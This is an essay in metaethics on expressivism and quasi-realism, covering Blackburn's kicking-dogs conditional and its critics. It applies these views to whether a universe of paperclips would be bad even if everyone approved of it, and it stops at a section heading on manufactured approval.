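# Expressivism, quasi-realism and the condemnation of valueless futures

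## Moral judgments as attitudes, and the question about a worthless future

Metaethics is the study of what moral judgments are and what, if anything, makes them true. Moral realists think that these judgments are attempts to describe facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. Expressivists think that moral judgments express attitudes, such as approval and disapproval. The two groups seem bound to disagree about a sentence like "A universe of paperclips would be bad even if everyone then approved of it." The example comes from Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which eventually uses everything within reach to make them. The paperclip universe stands for any future that contains nothing of value.

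A realist can easily assert the sentence. The philosopher David Enoch is the best-known defender of robust realism, a strong form of the view. His paper *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* argues that there are truths about what we ought to do or value that we discover rather than create and that cannot be reduced to natural facts. Björnsson and Francén Olinder add, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, that on Enoch's view our moral judgments represent these truths. If badness is a fact of that sort, something can be bad even if everyone approves of it.

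In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, Enoch bases a test for objectivity on a joke. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's disgusting. The joke works because spinach is disgusting only in the sense that the child dislikes it. But it isn't funny when someone is glad not to live in the Middle Ages because she would then have had false beliefs about the earth's orbit. Nor is it funny when someone is relieved not to be among the admirers of a paperclip universe because they admire something worthless. This is evidence about how we think, and Enoch treats such thoughts as a starting point that argument may force us to revise. Still, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to explain moral judgment without independent facts.

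### Expressing an attitude and reporting one

Expressivists hold that a person who says "Lying is wrong" expresses disapproval of lying. As Schroeder (2008) explains in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*, an expressivist tells us what a sentence means by telling us what it is to think it. To think that grass is green is to have a belief about grass, while to think that lying is wrong is to be against lying, an attitude that moves a person to act but does not describe the world. Expressivists differ over the exact state of mind. Blackburn usually speaks of approval and disapproval, and Gibbard of plans.

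Expressivism is easily mistaken for subjectivism, the view that what is good or wrong depends on the attitudes of some person or group, usually after ideal reflection. On the simplest subjectivist view, "Lying is wrong" reports that the speaker disapproves of lying. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, illustrates the consequence with Fred, who disapproves of lying, and Susan, who does not. If each is reporting an attitude, Fred's "Lying is wrong" and Susan's "Lying is not wrong" are both true, and it becomes hard to see what they are arguing about. According to expressivism, Fred and Susan are expressing their attitudes, not reporting anything. Fred is against lying, Susan tolerates it, and their attitudes conflict, like those of two people who want to go to different places together.

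The difference matters for the paperclip sentence. If "bad" reports the attitudes of whoever is around at the time, the sentence is false, since by hypothesis those people approve. If it reports the current speaker's attitude, the sentence may well be true, but only as a claim about her, and future admirers who call their universe good will be saying something just as true about themselves. Neither reading is close to what a realist means.

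Blackburn's *An Ethical Dialogue*, a short piece in three voices, gives reasons to prefer attitudes to facts here, even though facts fit the way people talk. Its expressivist asks what kind of existence moral demands could have, and who issues them, since nature is indifferent to how we behave. The expressivist also asks why anybody should care about such demands if they existed apart from human pleasures and pains. Attitudes raise neither puzzle, because everyone agrees that people have them, and it is no mystery that a person who is against cruelty tries to stop it.

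### Earning the right to talk like a realist

Expressivists must also explain why people say things about morality that seem to make sense only if realists are right, such as that it is true that lying is wrong, that they might be mistaken about it, and that it would be wrong whatever anyone thought. Blackburn says in an interview with Dall'Agnol, *Quasi-Realism in Moral Philosophy* (2002), that around 1970 the emotivists, the expressivists' predecessors, were in retreat because critics had shown that they could not account for how moral language works. In 1977 John Mackie concluded that the emotivists were right about the world but that ordinary speakers were in error, because their talk presupposes moral facts and there are none. Blackburn agreed with the emotivists about the world but thought there was nothing wrong with ordinary moral talk.

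Blackburn's answer was quasi-realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and quasi-realism* describes it as more a programme than a position, in which the quasi-realist starts with attitudes and tries to earn the right to say everything a realist says. Berker's *Quasi-Dependence* (2020) lists some of the sentences at stake, including "I think kicking trees is wrong, but I might be mistaken about that" and the denial that kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it. The denial has long been Blackburn's test case. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012), most contemporary noncognitivists (the wider family to which expressivists belong) pursue the programme.

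Quasi-realists mainly rely on reading a realist-sounding sentence as the expression of one more attitude, often an attitude to other attitudes. In Streumer's examples, someone who says that we can be mistaken about what is wrong may be expressing approval of being willing to revise one's disapprovals in response to new information. Someone who says that at least one of two people who disagree is mistaken may be expressing disapproval of one person's approving, and another's disapproving, of the same thing in response to the same facts. Quasi-realists similarly read claims that an act would be wrong whatever we thought, along with the paperclip sentence, as moral verdicts that the speaker makes from within her own values.

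A realist may object that moral sentences can be true and attitudes cannot. To answer this, the quasi-realist needs deflationism about truth, the view that calling a sentence true adds nothing to asserting it. If truth required matching an independent fact, an expressivist could never call a moral sentence true. But if "It is true that lying is wrong" means no more than "Lying is wrong", anyone entitled to say the second is entitled to say the first. Deflationists treat "belief" and "property" the same way, so we can say that lying has the property of being wrong as soon as we can truly say that it is wrong. Deflationism also helps with the disagreement between Fred and Susan. Calling both of their judgments true would mean disapproving of lying and tolerating it at once, so nobody who has made up her mind will do it. Blackburn applies this to whether we must give part of our income to charity.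 Once we decide that we must, we think it is true that we must, and he sees no further question about truth to settle.

If a quasi-realist may speak of moral truth, moral properties and mind-independent wrongness, it is no longer obvious how he differs from the realist he set out to oppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts maintaining that difference among the programme's main challenges. Blackburn replied to Dall'Agnol that an expressivist can perhaps do without a robust notion of truth but does need a robust notion of representation. A statement that there is a table in the room has to fit the facts about the room. Promising something or greeting a friend does not have to fit the facts in that way, and Blackburn thinks moralising is also, at bottom, a practical activity. He concedes that expressivists could not defend their position without this contrast.

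The paperclip sentence raises a further difficulty because it is a conditional. Someone who says "If lying is wrong, then breaking promises is wrong" need not disapprove of lying, so "lying is wrong" cannot express her disapproval there. Yet the words must mean the same in the conditional as they do on their own, or we could not combine the conditional with "Lying is wrong" and infer that breaking promises is wrong. We would be equivocating, like a person who reasons that Barclays is a bank, that banks are the edges of rivers, and so that Barclays is the edge of a river. This is the Frege-Geach problem, which Peter Geach and John Searle raised independently in the 1960s. Schroeder traces the replies. Their general strategy, which R. M. Hare set out in 1970, is to say what a complex sentence expresses as a function of what its parts express. Blackburn proposed that the conditional expresses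 disapproval of combining disapproval of lying with a lack of disapproval of breaking promises. A person who accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion is then in a state of which she herself disapproves. But Mark van Roojen pointed out in 1996 that, on this account, "It is wrong to disapprove of lying and not disapprove of breaking promises" expresses the same attitude as the conditional, and that sentence, together with "Lying is wrong", does not entail that breaking promises is wrong. Blackburn's account therefore shows that the person is hypocritical, but not that she contradicts herself. Schroeder concludes that expressivists need attitudes that clash in the way that believing something clashes with believing its negation.

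Deflationism does not by itself solve the Frege-Geach problem. Woods, in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, adapts an example of James Dreier's in which the sentence "Bob is hiyo" is used only to greet Bob. We may add that "Bob is hiyo" is true just in case Bob is hiyo, but we still have no idea what "If Bob is hiyo, then he's in Princeton" could mean. The quasi-realist therefore still has to explain such constructions one at a time, and whether anyone has done so remains in dispute. Berker notes that nearly all critics of what quasi-realists say about mind-independence do not contest the account of conditionals. They object instead that the claim that morality depends on us has another reading, which a quasi-realist cannot deny so easily. It is fair to do the same in the paperclip case and suppose that some solution to the Frege-Geach problem works.

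### Who holds what

Blackburn, who began the programme, takes moral judgments to be practical attitudes, and he treats claims about their independence as moral claims too. Allan Gibbard treats judgments about what one ought to do as something like plans, and calls this a form of expressivism in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (2009). He has moved some way toward realism, however, and *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, by Schroeter and Schroeter, reports his claim to have bridged the gap between the two views. Sharon Street is an antirealist of another kind. Berker's teaching handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) attributes to her a definition on which antirealists deny that any normative truth holds independently of all our evaluative attitudes. She argues that quasi-realists who accept such independence face the same problems as realists.

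Enoch is a realist, and realism has been gaining supporters. Sepielli, reviewing Enoch's 2011 book in *Taking Morality Seriously*, thought realism of this broad type might already be the majority view among normative theorists. But realism has unresolved problems of its own. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) grants for the sake of argument that we know many mind-independent truths about what we ought to do, but argues that such knowledge, taken as knowledge of facts, does not settle what to do.

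### Five claims about the paperclip universe

A robust realist who calls the paperclip universe bad is making several claims, and a quasi-realist might recover some of them but not others.

One view is that a universe of paperclips is bad whatever anyone thinks of it. In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, Erdur quotes the realist Russ Shafer-Landau, who holds that true moral judgments are true independently of what any human being thinks of them in any circumstances. This includes what people who admire the paperclips think, and what people who have reflected perfectly think, so a subjectivist who ties value to ideal reflection must reject the view. According to Erdur, the realist would say that the people of a world that approves of genocide are corrupt and that genocide is just as wrong there.

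The paperclip universe is also bad because of what it is like, for example because nobody in it enjoys anything or loves anyone, and this is a separate claim. Erdur imagines someone who holds that genocide is wrong because two plus two equals four. This makes its wrongness fully independent of opinion, but the explanation is absurd because arithmetic has nothing to do with what is wrong with genocide. Expressivists want a relevant explanation as much as realists do. Sinclair, in *Free Thinking for Expressivists*, says that if he came to judge torture right, his judgment would be misguided because of the pain that torture causes. Erdur thinks realists also give an irrelevant reason if they hold that things are wrong ultimately because an independent reality makes them wrong. A realist can answer that the independent fact is just the fact that such a universe is bad, and that its joylessness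 is still the reason it is bad.

The realist claims that we have some reason to trust our judgment that a universe of paperclips would be worthless, since otherwise it might be splendid without our being able to tell. This claim is hard to defend if moral truths are independent of our attitudes. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, takes the hardest version of the challenge to be explaining why our normative beliefs match the independent truths. He answers with an evolutionary story in which the two agree by a kind of pre-established harmony, without the truths having caused the beliefs. Blackburn's account of moral knowledge is more modest. He told Dall'Agnol that he would claim to know that one shouldn't be unkind to children, but not that there ought to be a minimum wage, because he can imagine an economist changing his mind about wages. On this account,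 claiming knowledge signals that one sees no possibility of being persuaded otherwise. This describes confidence well, but a realist will also want to know why the confidence is justified.

Realists still insist that we could be wrong about the paperclips, because moral facts independent of our opinions may differ from even our most careful ones. Quasi-realists interpret the thought that we could be wrong as approval of being ready to revise our attitudes in response to new information. This works well in ordinary cases. For example, a person might learn that the paperclips are conscious and happy, and reconsider. It is less clear how this interpretation helps someone who has all the information but suspects that her values themselves are at fault.

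Successors who disagree with us, whether they are our changed descendants, aliens or artificial agents, are mistaken and not merely different. The principle that one of two people who disagree must be mistaken does not tell us which one. To conclude that the successors are the mistaken ones, we have to judge that the universe is bad. Blackburn readily says that people who disagree with him are mistaken. If we are settled in our view, we think dissenters are wrong, and the relativist who grants each side its own truth has only avoided deciding. But successors who are settled in their approval of paperclips can say the same of us with equal right. The realist holds that one party has the facts wrong, and that which party it is does not depend on who is speaking.

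## Kicking dogs in a world that approves of it

In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Blackburn tests quasi-realism on the claim that if we approved of kicking dogs, it would be right to kick them. An expressivist seems to have to accept this claim. If calling an act wrong only expresses an attitude, and there is no moral fact for the attitude to match, then the act's wrongness seems to depend only on us. Blackburn denies that this follows. He had argued the point in 1981 and returned to it in 1993 and 1998, and Gibbard argues similarly in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990).

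### The conditional as a moral claim

Blackburn asks what a person would be expressing if she sincerely said that approval would make kicking dogs right. His answer uses the idea of a moral sensibility, a person's set of dispositions to form moral attitudes in response to what she believes and perceives. Most of us disapprove when we learn that someone has hurt a dog by kicking it. The speaker instead favours a sensibility on which we find out what people think of kicking dogs and then approve or disapprove accordingly. Blackburn thinks that nice people oppose this sensibility. The reason not to kick a dog is the pain it causes, and a dog would feel just as much pain in a world that approved. So he says that kicking dogs would be wrong even if we all approved of it.

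The argument depends on our judging the imagined world by the attitudes we have now, so we disapprove of kicking dogs there even though its inhabitants approve of it. Similarly, someone who gives her car keys to a friend before a party is deciding now about a situation in which she will want to drive. Gibbard took moral judgments in 1990 to express the acceptance of norms, so he can say that a person accepts a norm against kicking dogs that also covers situations in which she would no longer accept it.

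Quasi-realists do accept a similar conditional, that if we approved of kicking dogs, we would call it right. Sinclair regards this as harmless because it is about which judgments we would make and leaves open whether they would be good.

Sinclair also works out in detail what rejecting Blackburn's conditional involves. He begins with a statement of mind-independence that realists and expressivists can both accept, namely that whether the word "wrong" correctly applies to kicking dogs does not depend on whether we apply it. Anyone who says this denies both of the following, where x is anything we might judge and M is a moral word:

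- If we think that x is M, then x is M.
- If we do not think that x is M, then x is not M.

He then explains conditionals by the commitments speakers make in asserting them. Someone who says "If it rains, it pours" commits herself to believing that it is pouring if she comes to believe that it is raining, and to giving up the belief that it is raining if she rejects the belief that it is pouring. Blackburn describes this as tying oneself to a tree. The commitments can involve attitudes as well as beliefs, so someone who says that kicking dogs is right if we think it right commits herself to approving of it once she believes that we approve. Someone who denies the conditional rejects that commitment, which is more than lacking it, just as an atheist, unlike an agnostic, is ready to argue with people who believe in God. She is ready to oppose people who think their own approval is enough to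 make kicking dogs right.

On this account, the internal reading, a dispute about mind-independence is a moral dispute. Blackburn's criticisms of his opponent mostly fit it. In the examples Sinclair collects, Blackburn calls the opponent's view "absurd" in 1981, not one for "nice people" in 1984, "immodest" in 1993 and not "admirable" in 1998. Apart from "absurd", these words criticize a person's character rather than a faulty inference. Berker also quotes Blackburn as writing in 1993, "Talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing". Berker objects that no conditional captures the claim that kicking dogs is wrong *because* we disapprove of it, but the internal reading faces other objections even if we keep to conditionals.

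### A reading from outside morality

According to Berker, the standard objection, which Rasmussen made in 1985 and Cassam in 1986, is that Blackburn neglects an external reading of the claim that kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it. He may be able to deny it as a moral claim, but it can also be read as a claim about the status of morality, and the critics think that an expressivist has to accept it on that reading. Within a game of chess, a bishop moves diagonally whatever the players would like, but we can also step back from the game and say that bishops move diagonally only because people adopted that rule. The critics think that expressivists can likewise insist, while they are moralising, that opinion doesn't matter to whether kicking dogs is wrong, but that when they step back they have only attitudes with which to explain the wrongness.

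Moore (2002), in *Quasi‐realism and Relativism*, starts from Blackburn's own summary, that an ethic reflects people's attitudes and dispositions in the form of propositions. It seems to follow that people with different attitudes would have different ethics with equal claims to truth, which is one reasonable meaning of "relativism". Moore allows that this relativism might amount to no more than the abstract possibility of an ethic that rivals the human one, though it might also lend legitimacy to the ethics of human groups actually in conflict. But if ethics could not vary at all with attitudes, it would be hollow to say that an ethic reflects them.

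A quasi-realist can accept part of this. People with different attitudes would make different judgments, and a society could regard kicking dogs as harmless sport. But the quasi-realist need not agree that its ethic has an equal claim to truth. Given deflationism, he could call that ethic true only if he shared its view of kicking dogs, and he thinks kicking them is cruel. The analogy with chess fails here. We accept that bishops would have moved straight ahead if people had adopted another rule, because we judge the moves in the imagined game by the imagined rule. But we don't judge the kicks in the imagined society by its approval.

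Köhler (2014), in *Expressivism and Mind-Dependence*, argues that expressivism does not and cannot make morality depend on minds in any objectionable way, and suggests why philosophers so often think it does. Schroeder (2010), in *Does Expressivism Have Subjectivist Consequences?*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing moral sentences with ordinary ones. Someone who held that "Grass is green" means the same as "I believe that grass is green" would have to accept that grass wouldn't be green if she didn't believe it was. She would be confusing expressing a belief with reporting it. Expressivists hold that "Stealing is wrong" is related to disapproval of stealing exactly as "Grass is green" is related to the belief that grass is green. So if it doesn't follow that the colour of grass depends on our beliefs, it doesn't follow that the wrongness of stealing depends on our disapproval.

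Schroeder uses the comparison to answer Shafer-Landau, who argued that expressivists must accept that stealing is wrong if and only if they disapprove of it. Schroeder agrees that an expressivist cannot coherently deny this. But nobody can coherently say "The earth is round, but I don't believe that it is" either, and we don't conclude from this that the earth's shape depends on what anyone believes.

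This is a good answer to the charge that expressivists must accept mind-dependence on the external reading, but it is less help to an expressivist who wants to assert mind-independence on that reading. When we step back from our belief that grass is green, the grass is still there, and its colour helps to explain why we have the belief. An expressivist who steps back from his disapproval of kicking dogs finds dogs, pain and people who are against causing it, and he does not need wrongness to explain their opposition. He can say that the external question has no answer, or that it is the moral question again. A robust realist thinks that it has an answer, and that the wrongness is there independently of us.

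C. S. Jenkins pressed this point in 2005 by distinguishing what it takes for something to be wrong from what it is for it to be wrong. Sinclair illustrates the distinction with the television character Blackadder, who only has to break into a song about a goblin to be funny, but whose being funny consists in his making us laugh. Similarly, perhaps an act has to cause pain to be wrong, but its being wrong consists in our disapproving of it. Sinclair replies that expressivism is "a theory of judgement, not of value". Expressivists say that *judging* an act wrong is having an attitude to it, but they make no such claim about its *being* wrong. He also doubts that ordinary people have any view about what being wrong consists in. If they don't, quasi-realists need not reproduce one.

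If pressed, Sinclair would say that an act is wrong when the standards of morality warrant a certain negative attitude to it, and he understands morality as a practice of coordinating our attitudes and actions. Applying this account to Blackburn's example is risky. A society could coordinate very well around the view that dogs are there to be kicked, since the dogs take no part in the coordinating. We could insist that the standards include concern for dogs, but then we would be making a moral judgment rather than speaking from outside morality. A quasi-realist seems safer relying on the doubt about what ordinary people mean.

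### Whether a person who moralises could deny it

Zangwill objected in 1994 that anyone who grasps moral concepts already accepts mind-independence. They must understand that people can apply these concepts wrongly, since otherwise there could be no moral argument, and nobody could apply a concept wrongly if applying it were enough to make it apply. But people can give up a moral opinion and go on having others. Zangwill concluded that mind-independence is not a moral opinion, and that the internal reading is therefore mistaken.

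Sinclair agrees that mind-independence is a conceptual truth but thinks the internal reading can explain why. He imagines Freddy, who uses the word "blad" to express disapproval and thinks he is correct whenever he calls something blad. If someone asks Freddy why kicking dogs is blad, he can only say that he thinks it is, or that he disapproves of it, and neither answer gives anyone else a reason to disapprove. Faye also expresses disapproval, with the word "bland", but she does not think that her using the word makes it correct. If someone asks her why kicking dogs is bland, she can say that it hurts them, which might persuade the person asking. Sinclair thinks the purpose of moral language is to help people coordinate their attitudes and live together. Freddy's word is no use for this, so it isn't a moral word. A person must therefore share Faye's attitude to moralise, but it is still a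 moral attitude. Sinclair compares this with descriptive concepts that a person grasps only if she applies them to some typical cases.

This reply changes Blackburn's argument. Sinclair admits that our reason for having Faye's attitude is now that we could not coordinate without it, rather than that the alternative is immodest or not admirable. He also limits the conceptual truth to independence from the judger's own moral judgments. Someone might hold that an act is wrong if it makes Gordon Brown, then the British prime minister, blush. Her morality is implausible, but she has not misunderstood what a moral concept is, because she can allow that any moral judgment might be mistaken, including Brown's.

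The limit matters in a world that approves of kicking dogs. Someone might hold that whatever most people approve of is right. She can be wrong about what most people approve of, so she can apply the word "right" wrongly. If asked why an act is wrong, she can say that most people are against it, which sometimes persuades others to go along. Freddy's case doesn't show that she isn't moralising. To reject her view, a quasi-realist has to return to Blackburn's criticism and say that she is paying attention to her neighbours when she should be paying attention to the dog. This seems right, but it is a moral criticism, and we can defend it only with our other moral views.

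### What most people take the claim to be

Most metaethicists think that someone who says kicking dogs would be wrong whatever we thought is making a claim about morality rather than a moral claim. Sun (2022), in *Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence*, asks why so few people have noticed that it is a moral claim, if Blackburn is right that it is. According to Sun, cognitivists, who think that moral judgments are beliefs, can easily explain why quasi-realists disagree with them. Expressivists have no moral facts that could either depend on opinion or be independent of it, so they need to find another meaning for the sentence. Quasi-realists have more trouble explaining why cognitivists are mistaken. If the sentence makes a moral claim, it is compatible with every theory of what moral claims are, so nothing in cognitivism should lead anyone to misread it.

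Sun argues that ordinary people also tend to understand the claim as cognitivists do. As evidence, Sun cites a common objection from people without training in moral philosophy, that expressivism makes morality depend on us. Sun also gives a thought experiment in which a group of people accept mind-independence, as we do, until a catastrophe transforms their characters and they change all their moral views. If they take their new views seriously, we would still expect them to deny that thinking an act wrong makes it wrong. But if this denial were one of their moral views, it should have changed with the rest.

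A quasi-realist might suggest that mind-independence seems not to be a moral claim because anyone who denied it would seem not to be talking about morality at all. Sun points out that the same is true of the claim that it is wrong to torture a baby for fun, which everyone recognises as a moral claim. The conditional form doesn't explain the mistake either. "If doing so killed an innocent person, it would be wrong" is also a conditional, and we can easily imagine people with a different outlook rejecting it.

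Sun also thinks that Sinclair's reply to Zangwill does not help, because it shows at most that people need Faye's attitude to *use* moral concepts. A person can know how to use a racist slur, and know that its users express contempt, without feeling contempt herself. Sun therefore changes the thought experiment so that the catastrophe has altered what people would think if they made moral judgments, but they are not making any at the moment. They do not currently need Faye's attitude, yet we still believe that they are disposed to accept mind-independence.

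A quasi-realist could answer that cognitivism does lead people to read the claim differently. Cognitivists think that moral sentences, including "Kicking dogs would be wrong even if it were legal", describe facts. So they also take "Kicking dogs would be wrong even if we approved of it" to describe what the facts would be if our opinions changed. This follows from how they understand the word "wrong", which quasi-realists already dispute. It may also be easy to confuse the sentence with the claim that we would still call kicking dogs wrong if we approved of it, which is false and really is about our judgments.

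As for the catastrophe, it is hard to imagine people changing their moral views on literally everything. We probably imagine that they reach new verdicts about lying, killing and dogs but still try to be consistent and give reasons. If Sinclair is right, nobody can reason with others about morality without Faye's attitude, so we assume that these people have it too. The same goes for people who are not judging anything at the moment, as long as they are disposed to make moral judgments and not judgments like Freddy's. The slur example is more difficult. Someone who understands moral language but never moralises can surely see that thinking an act wrong doesn't make it wrong, but on the internal reading she can't sincerely say so without having a moral attitude. A quasi-realist would have to say that she is only describing how people who moralise think, as an atheist might say that God is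 omnipotent.

Sun expects any explanation of the supposed mistake to be ad hoc. The explanation from coordination isn't ad hoc, since Sinclair gave it in answer to Zangwill. But it applies only to the claim that wrongness doesn't depend on our own judgments. Many people would probably also take the claim that wrongness doesn't depend on what most people approve of to be about the nature of morality, and the quasi-realist still needs another explanation for that.

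### Saying everything that a realist says

If these answers succeed, the quasi-realist and the realist both say that kicking dogs is wrong, that this is true, and that it would be wrong in a world that approved of it. In *Quasi-Realism is Fictionalism* (2005), David Lewis asked how they then differ, and answered that the quasi-realist is making believe that he is a realist. Moral fictionalists such as Richard Joyce think we should go on calling things wrong but admit, when pressed in a philosophy seminar, that we don't believe what we say. Blackburn replied that he isn't pretending. Jenkins pointed out in 2006 that Lewis seemed to assume a moral sentence must express either belief in an independent fact or make-believe about one, and expressivists think it expresses neither.

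Schwarz's blog post *Lewis on Quasi-Realism* argues that Lewis had a better argument than this. Lewis used "moral realism" as a name for a particular theory, on which we can detect certain properties, and detecting them in something inevitably leads us to favour or oppose it. Blackburn can believe or disbelieve this theory like any other, and he disbelieves it. But he also wants to say that kicking dogs has the property of being wrong, that its wrongness is independent of our attitudes, that we can recognise wrongness, and that people who recognise it are inevitably against the act. Together, these statements seem to entail the theory. He could accept it and disown the expressivism he started from, but this would be a serious loss. Otherwise he has to assert the theory without believing it, which would make him a fictionalist about the theory, though not about whether it is wrong to kick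 dogs.

Blackburn's reply to Lewis distinguishes our moral practice from philosophical theories about it, and he claims to vindicate only the practice. A commenter on the post adds that whether the inference to the theory is valid depends on Blackburn's logic, which has to make ordinary moral arguments valid without letting us infer a realist theory from moral premises. Schwarz doubts that quasi-realists can reject an inference that seems valid, because they set out to explain our practice as it is. Blackburn faces the same difficulty when he counts "Kicking dogs would be wrong even if we approved of it" as part of the practice. If he is entitled to do so, he needs a reason for not also counting the next few steps towards realism.

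Kramer (2017), in *There's Nothing Quasi About Quasi-Realism*, sees no need for such a reason, because he thinks that quasi-realists are moral realists. He separates quasi-realism from expressivism. Expressivism, properly understood, is an account of what people achieve by making moral statements, such as coordinating their conduct, and not of what the statements mean. He compares it with H. L. A. Hart's explanation of the rules by which officials identify, change and apply the law. Hart imagined a society without such rules to show what they do for us, but he didn't claim that their effects are always good, and they have also helped to sustain slavery. Quasi-realism is about morality itself. A quasi-realist holds on moral grounds that basic moral principles are independent of our minds, that many moral questions have correct answers and that we can know some of them. Kramer thinks that moral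 realism should never have been more than this.

On Kramer's view, people in a society that approves of kicking dogs could use moral language for every purpose expressivists say it has, and their judgment about dogs would still be odious. This seems a better answer to the external reading than Sinclair's, because Kramer's expressivist makes no claim about what being wrong consists in. But Kramer gives up expressivism as a theory of meaning, which is where most expressivists start, and he says his account does not fit some of Blackburn's writings, especially the early ones. He also secures agreement with realists partly by defining realism so that it is not a doctrine about arcane entities whose nature is a non-ethical matter. A robust realist like Enoch could fairly reply that this definition leaves out the view he was trying to defend.

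Salinger (2024), in *Expressivism and moral independence*, also thinks that only moral argument can settle whether morality depends on us. But he adds that the claim that moral judgments are attitudes may be relevant to moral questions even if it isn't itself a moral claim. So we cannot assume that a person who became convinced of expressivism would have no reason to reconsider whether kicking dogs is wrong. Blackburn would need a moral argument to answer this too, and a natural one is that a theory about our judgments makes no difference to how much a kick hurts.

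Some realists can also close the gap between their view and quasi-realism. Streumer argues that reductive realists, who think that normative properties are identical with descriptive ones, can copy the quasi-realist's moves, and that the remaining difference between their view and expressivism is unimportant. The difference between robust realism and quasi-realism is harder to dismiss, because robust realists and quasi-realists give different reasons for the sentences they share. Sinclair shows this with the word "circular". A plate would be circular whatever we thought, and his account of the conditionals works for plates just as it does for dogs. We reject ways of forming beliefs that let opinion settle a plate's shape because we want our beliefs to match the world. A robust realist gives the same reason for not letting opinion settle whether kicking dogs is wrong. Sinclair says instead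 that we need to coordinate our attitudes, and Blackburn says that anyone who waits to hear what other people think before objecting to cruelty has a bad character.

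## A universe of paperclips that everyone approves of

A quasi-realist can treat the sentence about paperclips much as Blackburn treats the one about kicking dogs. Someone who says that a universe of paperclips would be bad even if everyone then approved of it is judging that universe by her present attitudes, and she opposes letting its inhabitants' approval settle the question. The dog case is easier because dogs still feel pain in a world that approves of kicking them, so she can point to a victim. A paperclip universe may have no victims, and she objects that it lacks things she cares about, such as joy and love. Also, approval doesn't change how much a kick hurts, but a universe in which everyone approves of paperclips usually contains beings who approve. What we should say about it may depend on who they are, whether they feel anything and how they came to approve.

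### Two ways to score a world

Suppose that Clara judges a world only by how much joy, love and understanding there is in it, while Hugo also counts whether its inhabitants approve of it. To use illustrative numbers, both give a flourishing world 8 points for joy, 7 for love and 5 for understanding, and give a universe of paperclips nothing for any of these. Hugo then adds 30 points to any world that all its inhabitants approve of. Both call a world bad if it scores less than 10. Suppose also that the inhabitants of the paperclip universe feel nothing, whether or not they approve of it, and that any inhabitants who disapprove of the flourishing world belong to an austere religion that regards their own happy lives as sinful.

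| World | Clara's score | Hugo's score |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing, everyone approves | 20 | 50 |
| Flourishing, nobody approves | 20 | 20 |
| Paperclips, everyone approves | 0 | 30 |
| Paperclips, nobody approves | 0 | 0 |

Clara accepts the paperclip sentence and Hugo rejects it. To an expressivist, the scores record how strongly Clara and Hugo favour each world, and so which one they would choose. A realist could use the same table but would treat the scores as possibly mistaken estimates of how good the worlds are.

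Someone can agree that a universe of paperclips would be bad even if everyone approved of it, and still think that the approval would improve it. If Hugo added only 5 points for approval, he would give the paperclips 5 points when everyone approved of them. He would then agree with Clara that their universe was bad, but he would think it better than the same universe without the approval. To deny that approval improves it, someone has to add that the approval would not make the universe any less bad. Realists usually mean both claims, and a quasi-realist who has Clara's attitudes can make both.

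Suppose Clara and Hugo have to choose between paperclips with universal approval and a flourishing world that nobody approves of. Clara chooses the flourishing world, and Hugo, with his original 30 points for approval, chooses the paperclips. Hugo's choice loses 20 points by Clara's scores, and Clara's choice loses 10 by Hugo's. Neither has made a mistake in arithmetic or about what the two worlds are like. We can only say whose scoring is better by relying on some view of what matters in a world, which is what they disagree about.

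Clara and Hugo can still argue. Hugo may say that people should decide for themselves what kind of world to live in, and that Clara would impose on the inhabitants a life they reject. Clara may reply that, if Hugo is right, someone who had ruined the world could make up for it by getting everyone to like the ruins. Both are serious moral arguments, and a person who finds one more convincing is forming a moral opinion, as Blackburn's account would lead us to expect. This does not show that robust realists are wrong, because they also think Clara and Hugo disagree morally. They add that there is an independent fact about who is right.

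One might try to reject approval more quickly by showing that it makes no sense as a standard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, argues along these lines in *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012). He imagines three people finding a pie that belongs to nobody. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks a third each would be fair, and Xannon thinks the fair division takes equal account of everyone's ideas about fairness. Yudkowsky objects that fairness cannot simply be whatever everyone thinks is fair, because then their thoughts would have nothing to be about. Similarly, if being good were just being thought good, the admirers of a paperclip universe would have no idea what they were attributing to it.

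This is a good objection to defining "good" in terms of approval, but Hugo does not do this. He thinks that a world is better if its inhabitants like it, and they may like it for reasons that have nothing to do with what other people like. Someone who valued only approval could say the same without being confused, though we may think their values are bad.

### Who does the approving

Hugo could refine his view by counting only some kinds of approval. Clara gives approval no points, but she may still have to give points for something that comes with it.

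If the approvers enjoy looking at paperclips, Clara has to count their pleasure as joy, and their universe scores above zero. But she can still say that the pleasure makes the difference and the approval doesn't, because she would give the universe the same score if its inhabitants got as much pleasure from something else and had no opinion about paperclips. So a quasi-realist who shares her values can still say that approval doesn't matter, but may have to admit that this universe has some value.

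It is harder to say whether this universe is still bad. If Clara gives it 3 points for joy, it is bad by her standard. But if she adds up every inhabitant's joy, a universe with enough contented admirers of paperclips will score higher than any small flourishing world. She may instead think that pleasure in something trivial has little value. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, which includes "pleasures and satisfactions of all or certain kinds" and so leaves open whether pleasure in paperclips counts. Realists who think that there is a fact about this disagree about what it is, so having to argue about it is not a special problem for quasi-realists.

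The approvers might also have no experiences. Suppose that the universe contains only paperclips and machines that make them, protect them and resist any attempt to turn them into something else. If an attitude is a state that moves someone to act, an expressivist can't easily deny that these machines approve of paperclips, although whether they make moral judgments is a further question. Clara gives this universe no points, since nobody in it is glad that the paperclips exist. Hugo gives it 30 points, which makes his view look much worse than it did when the approvers were people who wanted to run their own lives. He could count approval only when somebody feels it. But if his reason is that approval is valuable only for the sake of the feeling, he has more or less adopted Clara's view.

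### Approval that someone has manufactured

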